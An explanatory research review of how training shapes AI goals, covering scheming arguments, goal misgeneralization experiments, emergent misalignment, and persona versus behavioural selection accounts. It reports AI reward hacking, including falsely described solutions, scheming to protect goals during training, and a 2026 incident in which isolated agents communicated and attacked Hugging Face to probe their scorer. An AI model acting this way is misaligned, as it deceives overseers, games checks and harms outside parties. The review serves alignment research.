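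The defender then proposed a specific measure, the share of all possible superintelligent weight settings in an enormous transformer that would be friendly. The writer found this more reasonable but gave a counterexample from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse, most would produce blobs of brain, and hardly any would produce something with legs. Yet natural selection readily produces intelligent animals with legs.

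By then the two held similar views. The defender illustrated his with made-up figures. A random superintelligent network might have one chance in 10^9999 of being friendly, one built from a model pre-trained on human text about 20%, and one with further training perhaps 50%. On these figures, the final estimate depends almost entirely on the training and hardly at all on the original count. Even if we counted friendly goals correctly, we might not know how dangerous a model is. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that AIs with alien motives can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter.

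### Arguments that follow the path of training

Carlsmith also objected that Belrose and Pope had answered only the arguments that compare finished models. His report contains two other arguments, which are based on the path SGD takes.

In one story Carlsmith discusses, a model picks up a long-term goal because pursuing it happens to go along with good performance. Once the model understands its training, it starts behaving well to protect that goal or gain power to pursue it. The number of possible goals matters much less here than why the model would come to care about anything beyond the episode, and Carlsmith considers that explanation one of the weaker parts of the story. Developers can also train against such goals early on, while the model still pursues them openly and loses reward for it. But a model that has learned from a huge amount of text may understand its situation almost from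 the start, which leaves little time for such training.

In the other case, the model already understands its training but has a goal that earns slightly less than full reward. SGD then changes the model in whatever way most easily raises the reward. Because so many goals lead to scheming, one of them may be close to the goal the model already has. For example, a model that wants gold coins in this episode would only have to start wanting them after the episode too. The count matters differently here, because the argument requires only that a schemer-like goal be near the model's current one, not that schemers fill most of the space.

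But SGD can't delete those words in one step, and it isn't clear that caring slightly more about the future would raise the reward. The intended goal may be just as close, since a model that understands its training already has the concepts that goal requires. Carlsmith thinks a schemer is most likely to arise if SGD reaches a schemer-like goal early in training and then gets stuck there, even though a direct comparison of finished models would favour a non-schemer.

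## Which goals do small trained agents acquire?

Researchers can observe the goals that training produces in agents small enough to train hundreds of times. These agents play simple video games and learn by reinforcement learning, in which gradient steps make an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected. In a typical experiment, two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour in a later test. An agent shows goal misgeneralization if it still plays well in the test but heads for the wrong place, whereas an agent that plays badly has lost its skill.

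### What each account predicts

If training drew uniformly from all the programs that fit the training levels, most agents would end up with bizarre goals, and two runs would rarely produce the same goal. Adding a few levels that rule out one wrong goal would barely help, because countless others would still fit.

If SGD builds programs incrementally and favours simple ones, a small agent should learn a proxy goal, one that correlates with reward during training and is easier to compute. Most training runs should produce the same goal, and a goal that earns reward early should be hard for later training to replace. If SGD is more like a random draw weighted towards simple programs, it should also favour simple proxies, but the order of training wouldn't matter.

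### A coin that moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which it starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

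The agent did pick up many coins by accident. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

To test whether the agent was heading for the wall or just going right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. Their training method also uses a "critic", which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference. So the critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different proxies from the same experience.

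Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was also enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere. This is strong evidence that training does not draw uniformly from the programs that fit the training levels. A vast number of programs would collect the coin in those levels and do something else in new ones, yet training found the intended rule.

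### Cheese, keys and gems

Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese after training, the mouse still went to the corner. They then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner during training, so that going to the corner no longer always worked. The mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

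In another maze, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys shown in its on-screen inventory. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because it happens more often than the reward.

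"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes a final maze experiment in which location was not a misleading cue. An agent trained to reach a yellow line was offered a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, apparently preferring colour to shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler version of this maze and found a more complicated explanation. A screen makes yellow from red and green light, which the agent receives as separate channels of numbers, so it can find a yellow line through either channel. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a green line, many agents preferred the line and others the gem, although they differed only in their random seed. An agent that had learned to use the green channel would recognise a green line more readily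 than a red one. The channel an agent used explained about half of the variation in a related preference.

Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

### How many examples does it take?

The 2% figure doesn't carry over to every task. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training levels in which the proxy and the intended goal reward different behavior, from 0.001% to 10%. Across several seeds, agents needed about 10% of such levels to learn the intended goal in a cheese-in-the-corner maze and in a version of keys and chests. In a maze where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough.

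A simple calculation shows why rare examples can fail to remove a proxy goal. Suppose the best possible score on each level is 1, and an agent that follows the proxy scores 1 when the two goals agree and 0 when they differ. If they differ in 1% of levels, the agent averages 0.99, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average score can leave the proxy in place. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved more generally that this outcome is possible, but how likely it is depends on the inductive bias.

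They also tested methods that look for levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score and train on those more often. In the corner maze, agents trained this way learned the intended goal when only 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some of the methods worked with fewer. The methods need a good estimate of the best possible score. On keys and chests, one of them did worse than ordinary training when its estimate was poor.

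### Goals left over from earlier training

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) looks at what happens when the goal changes during training. Brown and Young trained 108 maze agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, then trained most of them on a second object. Afterwards, they offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen.

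The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to score each object for each agent. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the agent chose the higher-scoring object more often. Features from the first stage kept some of their value after the second stage, even when the second object didn't share them.

A simplified version of their model shows how this can happen. Each colour and each shape has a value that starts at zero, and an object's value is the sum of its colour's value and its shape's value. Training raises the target's value to 1 and splits the increase equally between its two features.

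| Trained on | Red | Black | Cross | Value of red cross | Value of black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Then black cross | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 |

The black cross already has a value of 0.5 when the second stage starts, so "black" gains little. The agent ends up preferring the red cross, even though it trained on the black one last. Reversing the stages reverses the preference. The two-pattern network showed the same effect earlier, when a strong pattern removed the error that a weaker one needed to grow.

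The full model lets some features gain value faster than others. It has 57 adjustable parameters for 298 agents, each with 4.8 million weights. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. A version that ignored the first stage did clearly worse, but one that treated both stages as simultaneous did almost as well as the full model. So early training matters a good deal, and the order of the stages matters somewhat less. Brown and Young used only one seed per agent, which is a real weakness given how much seeds affected Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results.

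### Two goals in one network

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a mouse through a maze to cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

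The agent's choice between the cheese and the corner was partly predictable. Mini and colleagues took about 5,000 mazes and found the square in each where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. They then predicted the agent's choice from three distances: from the corner to the cheese, from the split to the cheese in a straight line, and from the split to the cheese in steps through the maze. These predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Straight-line distance mattered even after accounting for the number of steps, as if seeing cheese nearby made the agent pursue it.

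About halfway through the network, the activity of 11 of the 128 channels marks where the cheese is. Replacing this activity with activity from another maze changed the network's preferred move where the routes diverged in 40% of mazes if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that point in the network could often send the mouse to a new location.

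This bears on the dispute about whether networks have a "goal slot". The network seems to have had several overlapping goals, one of which was fairly easy to redirect. Editing a single number could redirect a whole route, which looks a lot like a slot, but the edit worked only partly, and less well for places far from the usual path to the corner. Moving the actual cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also track where the cheese is. The network also tended to head for the corner throughout.

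### Scoring the predictions

The idea that training draws a goal uniformly at random fits the evidence poorly. Agents learned proxies that people can recognize, Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour across several seeds, and small changes to the training data often produced the intended goal.

The simplicity-biased, incremental account does much better, and it deserves some credit because other researchers had proposed the corner maze and the keys-and-chests maze before anyone ran these experiments. But the designers chose games with an obvious proxy, so we can't infer from the results how often agents in general learn a proxy instead of the intended goal.

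Simplicity was also a poor guide to the details. It gave no clear basis for predicting whether agents would prefer colour or shape. Langosco and colleagues found that they preferred colour, while Brown and Young found that they usually preferred shape, and the colour result depended partly on how screens encode yellow. Nobody derived the 1%, 2% or 10% thresholds in advance, or predicted that one network would pursue both the cheese and the corner.

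A weighted draw also favours simple proxies, so it explains most of the same results. The effects of training order are evidence against it, but they are modest.

### Does an agent come to want reward?

None of these agents seems to have acquired reward itself as a goal. Alex Turner, who also worked on the maze network, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that we shouldn't expect them to. If someone presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a bin, each press strengthens whatever computation led to the action, such as "if there is trash in front of me, grab it". It strengthens thoughts about the button only if the robot was already having them and they helped produce the action. By the time the robot understands the button, it may care about trash and have no reason to press the button itself. It may even avoid pressing it, because that would change what it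 cares about.

Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward, such as reaching red objects when the target is the only red one. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, but most people don't make that their aim.

Paul Christiano replied in a comment that completing the task and earning reward rarely coincide perfectly. Once an agent understands the world well, "do what I expect to earn reward" will tend to earn more than "complete the task" wherever they differ, so gradient descent should favour it over time. If people give the rewards, for example, an agent can nearly always earn slightly more by working out what will impress them. Another commenter, Steve Byrnes, pointed out that an agent which already cares about the task might avoid the experiences that would change what it cares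 about.

Results from small agents support both sides. The mouse kept favouring the corner even when this reduced its reward, so selection doesn't automatically remove a proxy. But the CoinRun agent switched to the coin when the coin and the proxy led to different rewards in only 2% of levels. None of these experiments tests reward-seeking directly, because the agents could get reward only by playing the game. Turner later dropped part of his argument as it applied to language models, which have read about reward before reinforcement learning begins.

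*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* combines the two views. A motive gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Wanting reward, scheming, and a patchwork of narrow motives that together earn full reward all meet this condition. A patchwork doesn't cover new kinds of task, and each new kind strengthens whatever general motive can handle it. Varied training might therefore favour reward-seekers or schemers, while training with a few fixed kinds of reward might leave a patchwork in place. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward is a simple goal and that a model can pursue it directly, rather than as a means to some later aim. These arguments are about selection, and the state of the model before training could matter more.

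### Does training favour internal search?

Langosco and colleagues point out that an agent can misgeneralize without searching through plans. Running to the right, for example, could be little more than a reflex. The worry about mesa-optimizers concerns networks that do search. Hubinger and colleagues expected such networks to arise partly because a general search procedure has a short description.

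A common counterargument is that gradient descent works within a fixed limit on computation, not on program length. Trying many plans takes time and memory, which a network with perhaps 50 sequential steps could use for good direct rules instead. Human programmers like short search programs because writing code takes them a lot of effort and running it takes little. On this view, training should produce networks that are more like a thermostat, which reacts to the temperature without considering alternatives, than like a chess program.

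Critics say this argument contrasts direct rules with brute-force search, but most useful search uses rules to narrow the options. A person planning a trip, for example, uses learned rules of thumb to pick a few routes to consider. A network could do the same. Some critics also think simple procedures fill more of weight space, which would bring back a preference for short descriptions.

Evidence from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto target squares, counts against the strong claim that training avoids search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined an agent with no built-in planning procedure. The agent forms plans internally, and changing those plans changes what it does. It began to plan at about the same point in training as it began to benefit from extra computing time. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque,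 Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partly explains how a Sokoban network plans. Some channels store the direction in which a box will move from each square. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and negative values mark the obstacles.

Whether this is "search" depends on the definition. The network builds plans from both ends, which is a recognized search method but differs from listing finished plans and scoring each one. Its recurrent design helped, because applying the same layers repeatedly lets it carry out a procedure with many steps. Planning also matters more in Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner may be stuck for good, than in CoinRun, which mostly rewards running right. Gradient descent seems able to build a planner when the task requires one and the architecture allows it.

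## What decides the motives of a fine-tuned language model?

The maze and CoinRun agents started from random weights, so whatever goals they had came from training on those games. By contrast, developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text (pretraining), then fine-tune it on something narrower, such as example conversations or tasks with rewards. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that a network that can continue a speech by Barack Obama or a story about office rivals must already model what such people want. Fine-tuning can therefore strengthen a motive that the network already represents, rather than having to build one from nothing.

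Fine-tuning also tends to change the network's weights only slightly. LoRA, a popular method, freezes the original weights and adds a simple correction to some of them. If a layer's weights form a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, changing it freely means choosing 25 million numbers. The simplest LoRA correction, called rank-1, multiplies a column of 5,000 numbers by a row of 5,000, so it means choosing only 10,000. The fine-tuned model's motives therefore depend less on how many goals are possible than on which ones lie near the pretrained weights.

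### Random changes to a pretrained model

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how much useful behaviour is close to a pretrained model by adding small random numbers to all of its weights and testing the result on mathematics, programming, writing and chemistry. The share of random changes that improved accuracy rose steadily with model size, from 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt others.

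Gan and Isola then made up to 5,000 randomly altered copies of a model, kept the 50 that did best on a small set of examples, and decided each new answer by a vote among those 50. This mostly matched standard reinforcement learning for the same amount of training computation, although the comparison favoured the voting method because the standard methods gave only one answer per question. Guess and check seemed to work well for adjusting a trained model, but it achieved almost nothing when it started from random weights.

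Some of the improvement was shallow. On a set of school math problems, about 19 percentage points of the final accuracy came from putting correct answers in the required format, and about 12 came from solving problems the original model got wrong.

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains but got most of them without changing any weights. They gave each copy of a frozen model a fixed random preference for some tokens over others, and kept the same selection and voting. On a set of harder mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3%, compared with 74.7% for random changes to the weights. There may still be many specialists near the pretrained weights, but varied answers, selection and voting are enough to explain the gains.

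Both studies suggest that a good pretrained model needs only light selection to perform much better. But they measured skill, and we can infer little about what a model will try to do elsewhere from its score on mathematics problems.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer simple programming requests with insecure code. This narrow change in skill came with an apparent change of motive. As Marks and colleagues describe it, the models then expressed desires to harm humans or take over the world, although the training examples were about neither. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

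The most informative control used the same insecure code but changed the requests so that the user explicitly asked for it. Models trained this way did not become broadly misaligned, so the code can't be the whole cause.

Other researchers have produced the effect with risky financial advice and bad advice on car maintenance. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also used real answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Training on the most downvoted answers caused more broad misalignment than training on the most upvoted ones, but even the upvoted answers caused some. Part of the effect may therefore come from the model forgetting its earlier safety training, whatever the new data contain. The damage also varied by test question, with harmlessness scores ranging from 73, which counted as misaligned, to 99.

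According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), emergent misalignment occurs in many model families and even with a single rank-1 correction. But the amount measured in the same answers varies substantially with the AI judge and with the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. The usual scores also don't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect more brittle than earlier work had implied. Differences in the length of the training answers mostly explained why a few good examples had at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost immediately. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly push the models into misalignment and back. So narrow training can clearly cause broad misbehaviour, but any single figure for how often it does so depends heavily on the details.

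### Why doesn't the model just write bad code?

The insecure code is consistent with at least two motives. A model trained on it could be harmful in general or only when it writes code. The training of the agent with red doors was similarly ambiguous, but for the insecure code, researchers have compared the two solutions directly.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues trained both general and narrow solutions and compared their efficiency and stability. An efficient solution fits the training data with a small change to the weights, and a stable one keeps fitting the data when something disturbs those weights. Zhang and colleagues summarize the result as the general solution being much easier to reach than the narrow one. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* reports that the general solution also consistently achieved a lower loss on the narrow data.

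A toy model shows how the broader solution can need the smaller change. Suppose a network's tendency to give harmful advice is

3g + m on medical questions, and 3g on all other questions

where g is a weight on a general feature for harmfulness and m is a weight on a feature that is active only for medical questions. The 3 stands for the assumption that pretraining has given the general feature a stronger effect. Both weights start at zero, and fine-tuning on medical questions pushes the first expression to 1.

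A purely narrow solution needs m = 1, while a purely general one needs only g = 1/3. Gradient descent moves g three times as fast as m and stops at g = 0.3 and m = 0.1. The tendency to give harmful advice on every other subject is then 0.9, although no training example covered those subjects. If the medical feature had the stronger effect instead, the same training would leave that tendency at only 0.1. The outcome depends on features the network had before fine-tuning.

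This comparison is the most direct test so far of whether inductive bias predicts a motive. Soligo and colleagues measured two competing solutions in the same model, whereas the arguments about schemers relied on guesses about how many bits a goal takes. The motive that the bias favored is the one that actually appears. But other researchers had already discovered emergent misalignment, so the measurements explained a known result rather than predicting a new one. The easier solution was also the worse one here, which is a reason not to find simplicity bias reassuring.

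Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent broad misalignment by varying the step size during training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that none of 29 step-size schedules produced a model that behaved better in general and fitted the narrow data equally well. In most cases, broad misalignment increased as the training loss fell. They tested the schedules on only one model and one set of bad financial advice, so all the runs may have ended in the same region of weight space.

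They also found signs that the pretrained starting point influenced which questions the damage affected most. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in how badly it behaved on that question afterwards.

### Learning to cheat on the tests

In those experiments, the researchers supplied the bad behaviour. A model can also discover such behaviour through reinforcement learning. In reward hacking, a model earns reward without doing what the task's designers wanted, for example by writing a program that recognizes the tests and prints the expected answers.

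MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to reward hack on programming tasks also became misaligned more broadly. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* notes that they could prevent this by rewording the instructions during training, a technique called inoculation prompting. The new instructions make the hack acceptable, so the model learns to do what it was asked. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying. In related experiments, even a crude training instruction, telling the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant, made its bad behaviour spread less.

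The protection has limits. Anthropic found that training for longer on the same data sometimes weakened it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common countermeasures can hide emergent misalignment, which reappears when the context contains certain cues. Anthropic researchers have also produced a model that pursues reward hacks when it writes code but behaves well in conversation, so testing it only in conversation could miss the problem.

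Attempts to repeat the Anthropic result have had mixed success. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, used openly available models and tools. The models consistently learned to hack, but they showed severe misalignment only on some tests. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a variety of programming tasks with exploitable scoring. Both learned to hack, did so on quite different tasks too, and sought reward more than before. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, but neither model became broadly misaligned.

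OpenAI researchers, quoted in a comment on *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, similarly found no case in which their model adopted a misaligned persona when it took misaligned actions.

The set-up may explain part of the difference. The models in the Anthropic design received information about hacks before or during reinforcement learning, through a prompt or specially written documents, whereas Yudelson and Ivanov used reinforcement learning alone. Good behaviour can spread too. When OpenAI mixed a small share of examples that rewarded beneficial traits into otherwise ordinary reinforcement learning, the model's behaviour improved well beyond those examples.

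### Which character would do this?

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic explain emergent misalignment with a theory they call the persona selection model. In pretraining, the network learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional villains and AI systems. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, we should therefore ask what sort of character would respond that way.

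In the strictest version of this account, fine-tuning is Bayesian updating. Suppose the network starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that the Assistant is helpful rather than malicious. Suppose also that a helpful character would write insecure code without being asked 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. Each such example multiplies the odds of malice by 50, so the probability of malice rises to about 5% after one example, 71% after two and 99% after three. If the user asks for insecure code, both characters would write it about equally often, so the odds barely change, which explains why inoculation prompting works.

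Real networks don't update this neatly, but some experiments support the general idea. In a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, researchers found an internal feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment and also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Models trained to use archaic bird names have also given the number of US states as 38, as if the Assistant lived in the nineteenth century. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's answer with words about a secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Its training is very unlikely to have rewarded that goal, but stories about dangerous AI often feature it.

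The persona account doesn't by itself explain why the model doesn't select a character who is malicious only about code. That character fits the examples just as well, so the choice depends on how probable each character was before fine-tuning. Soligo and colleagues' measurements suggest that the network can reach the generally malicious character more easily.

### Which motive would survive training?

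*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Mallen and Shlegeris, starts from the reward instead. Reward-seeking, scheming and a combination of narrow motives could all earn full reward, so the paper adds prior likelihood, which covers everything else that makes a motive more or less probable. This includes the effects of pretraining, how simple the motive is, and how much thinking it requires.

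Mallen and Shlegeris don't expect training to find the motive with the highest reward. They compare their forecast to sampling from a posterior, in which training can still produce a motive that earns less reward if that motive was likely enough to begin with. Many current models, for instance, probably finish training without learning certain hacks that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them.

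The strict persona account describes training as a weighted draw from a set of characters, with the weights set by pretraining. The behavioural account starts from incremental modification, in which each step strengthens whatever produced the rewarded action. But it also predicts the result as a weighted draw, by combining reward with prior likelihood. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that this shortcut will fail if training is highly path-dependent. For example, a model that learned from early penalties to avoid one kind of hack might never try a subtler version that would have succeeded.

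The accounts agree about inoculation prompting for different reasons. On the persona account, the new instructions change what a hack implies about the Assistant's character. On the behavioural account, they let a model that simply follows instructions earn as much reward as one that cheats, so training no longer favours the cheating model.

The behavioural and persona accounts also disagree less about the insecure code than they might seem to. The models were trained only to imitate examples, which a model can do well with either a broadly malicious motive or a narrow one. On the behavioural account, the outcome therefore depends almost entirely on the prior likelihood of each motive, and the persona account is a theory of which motives are likely.

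The persona and behavioural accounts differ mainly over models under strong pressure to earn reward. The persona account predicts familiar human failings such as ambition or resentment. The behavioural account also allows for a persistent interest in the score that no likely human character would share. Yudelson and Ivanov's models fit the behavioural account better, because they cheated more and sought reward more without becoming villainous.

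### Agents that studied their scorer

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, about 1,200 heavily trained agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other found a way to communicate. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because of a mistake, many of the agents had impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked, not to steal the answers. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their results, although OpenAI had apparently not included such a check.

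This looks much more like pursuit of a passing score than like the malice of the models trained on insecure code. But a desire for their own score doesn't fully explain why some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail, in order to get information for the group. In some cases they believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they may have thought they had little to lose.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* cautions against inferring a motive directly from reward hacking. An agent that reward hacks might want reward, want to look successful, or have a collection of habits that happened to work in training. In a new situation, an agent that wants reward might find new ways to get it, while one with only habits probably wouldn't.

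The agents' reasoning also had human touches that a supporter of the persona account could point to, such as an excited "OH MY GOD!" on discovering the others. The incident had no control group, so we can't tell from it how much of the agents' interest in scoring came from reinforcement learning. METR also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

### Does longer reinforcement learning loosen the hold of pretraining?

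Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, describe reinforcement learning as amplifying behaviours that a model learned in pretraining. That is roughly what we should expect when training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With such a penalty, the ideal result gives each response a probability proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(reward/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model starts with a one-in-a-million chance of cheating, and cheating earns 1 more unit of reward than honest work. When β is 0.1, the final chance of cheating is about 2%. When β is 0.05, it is 99.8%. The starting probability never disappears from the formula, but a moderate change in the pressure can make it almost irrelevant.

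Actual training may not reach this ideal, because a model can't get a reward for something it never tries. If the chance of cheating is one in a million per attempt, the model has about a 10% chance of cheating at least once in 100,000 attempts, but will almost certainly do so in ten million. Longer training therefore gives unlikely behaviours more chances to earn a reward and become common. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that reward can likewise strengthen only the motives a model acts on during training, and that the model's pretrained characters influence which ones those are.

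The penalty does not reliably preserve the model's original motives. In the UK AI Security Institute's experiments, models trained with the penalty still learned to hack, and they falsely described solving the problem properly in their written reasoning. Models trained without it showed more emergent misalignment.

Marks and colleagues expect that much more reinforcement learning could produce goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from any character. Game-playing networks show that this is possible, since some reached superhuman strength at chess and Go from random weights, without any human examples. Fine-tuning also seems to add something new to language models, though perhaps not much. In one comparison, fewer than 1% of a fine-tuned model's internal features were specific to it. Developers greatly increased this kind of training in 2025, and Marks and colleagues report, as an intuition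 rather than a measurement, that they did not find the persona account any worse at predicting behaviour.

Mallen and Shlegeris expect the influence of pretraining to fade as selection gets stronger. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* goes further and argues that the persona account breaks down completely under strong reinforcement learning, though weak reinforcement learning may still look like the selection of a character. It leaves open where the change happens and how to measure it. To find out, one could give copies of the same pretrained model different amounts of reinforcement learning, then test them in situations where the most likely character and the most rewarded motive would lead to different choices.
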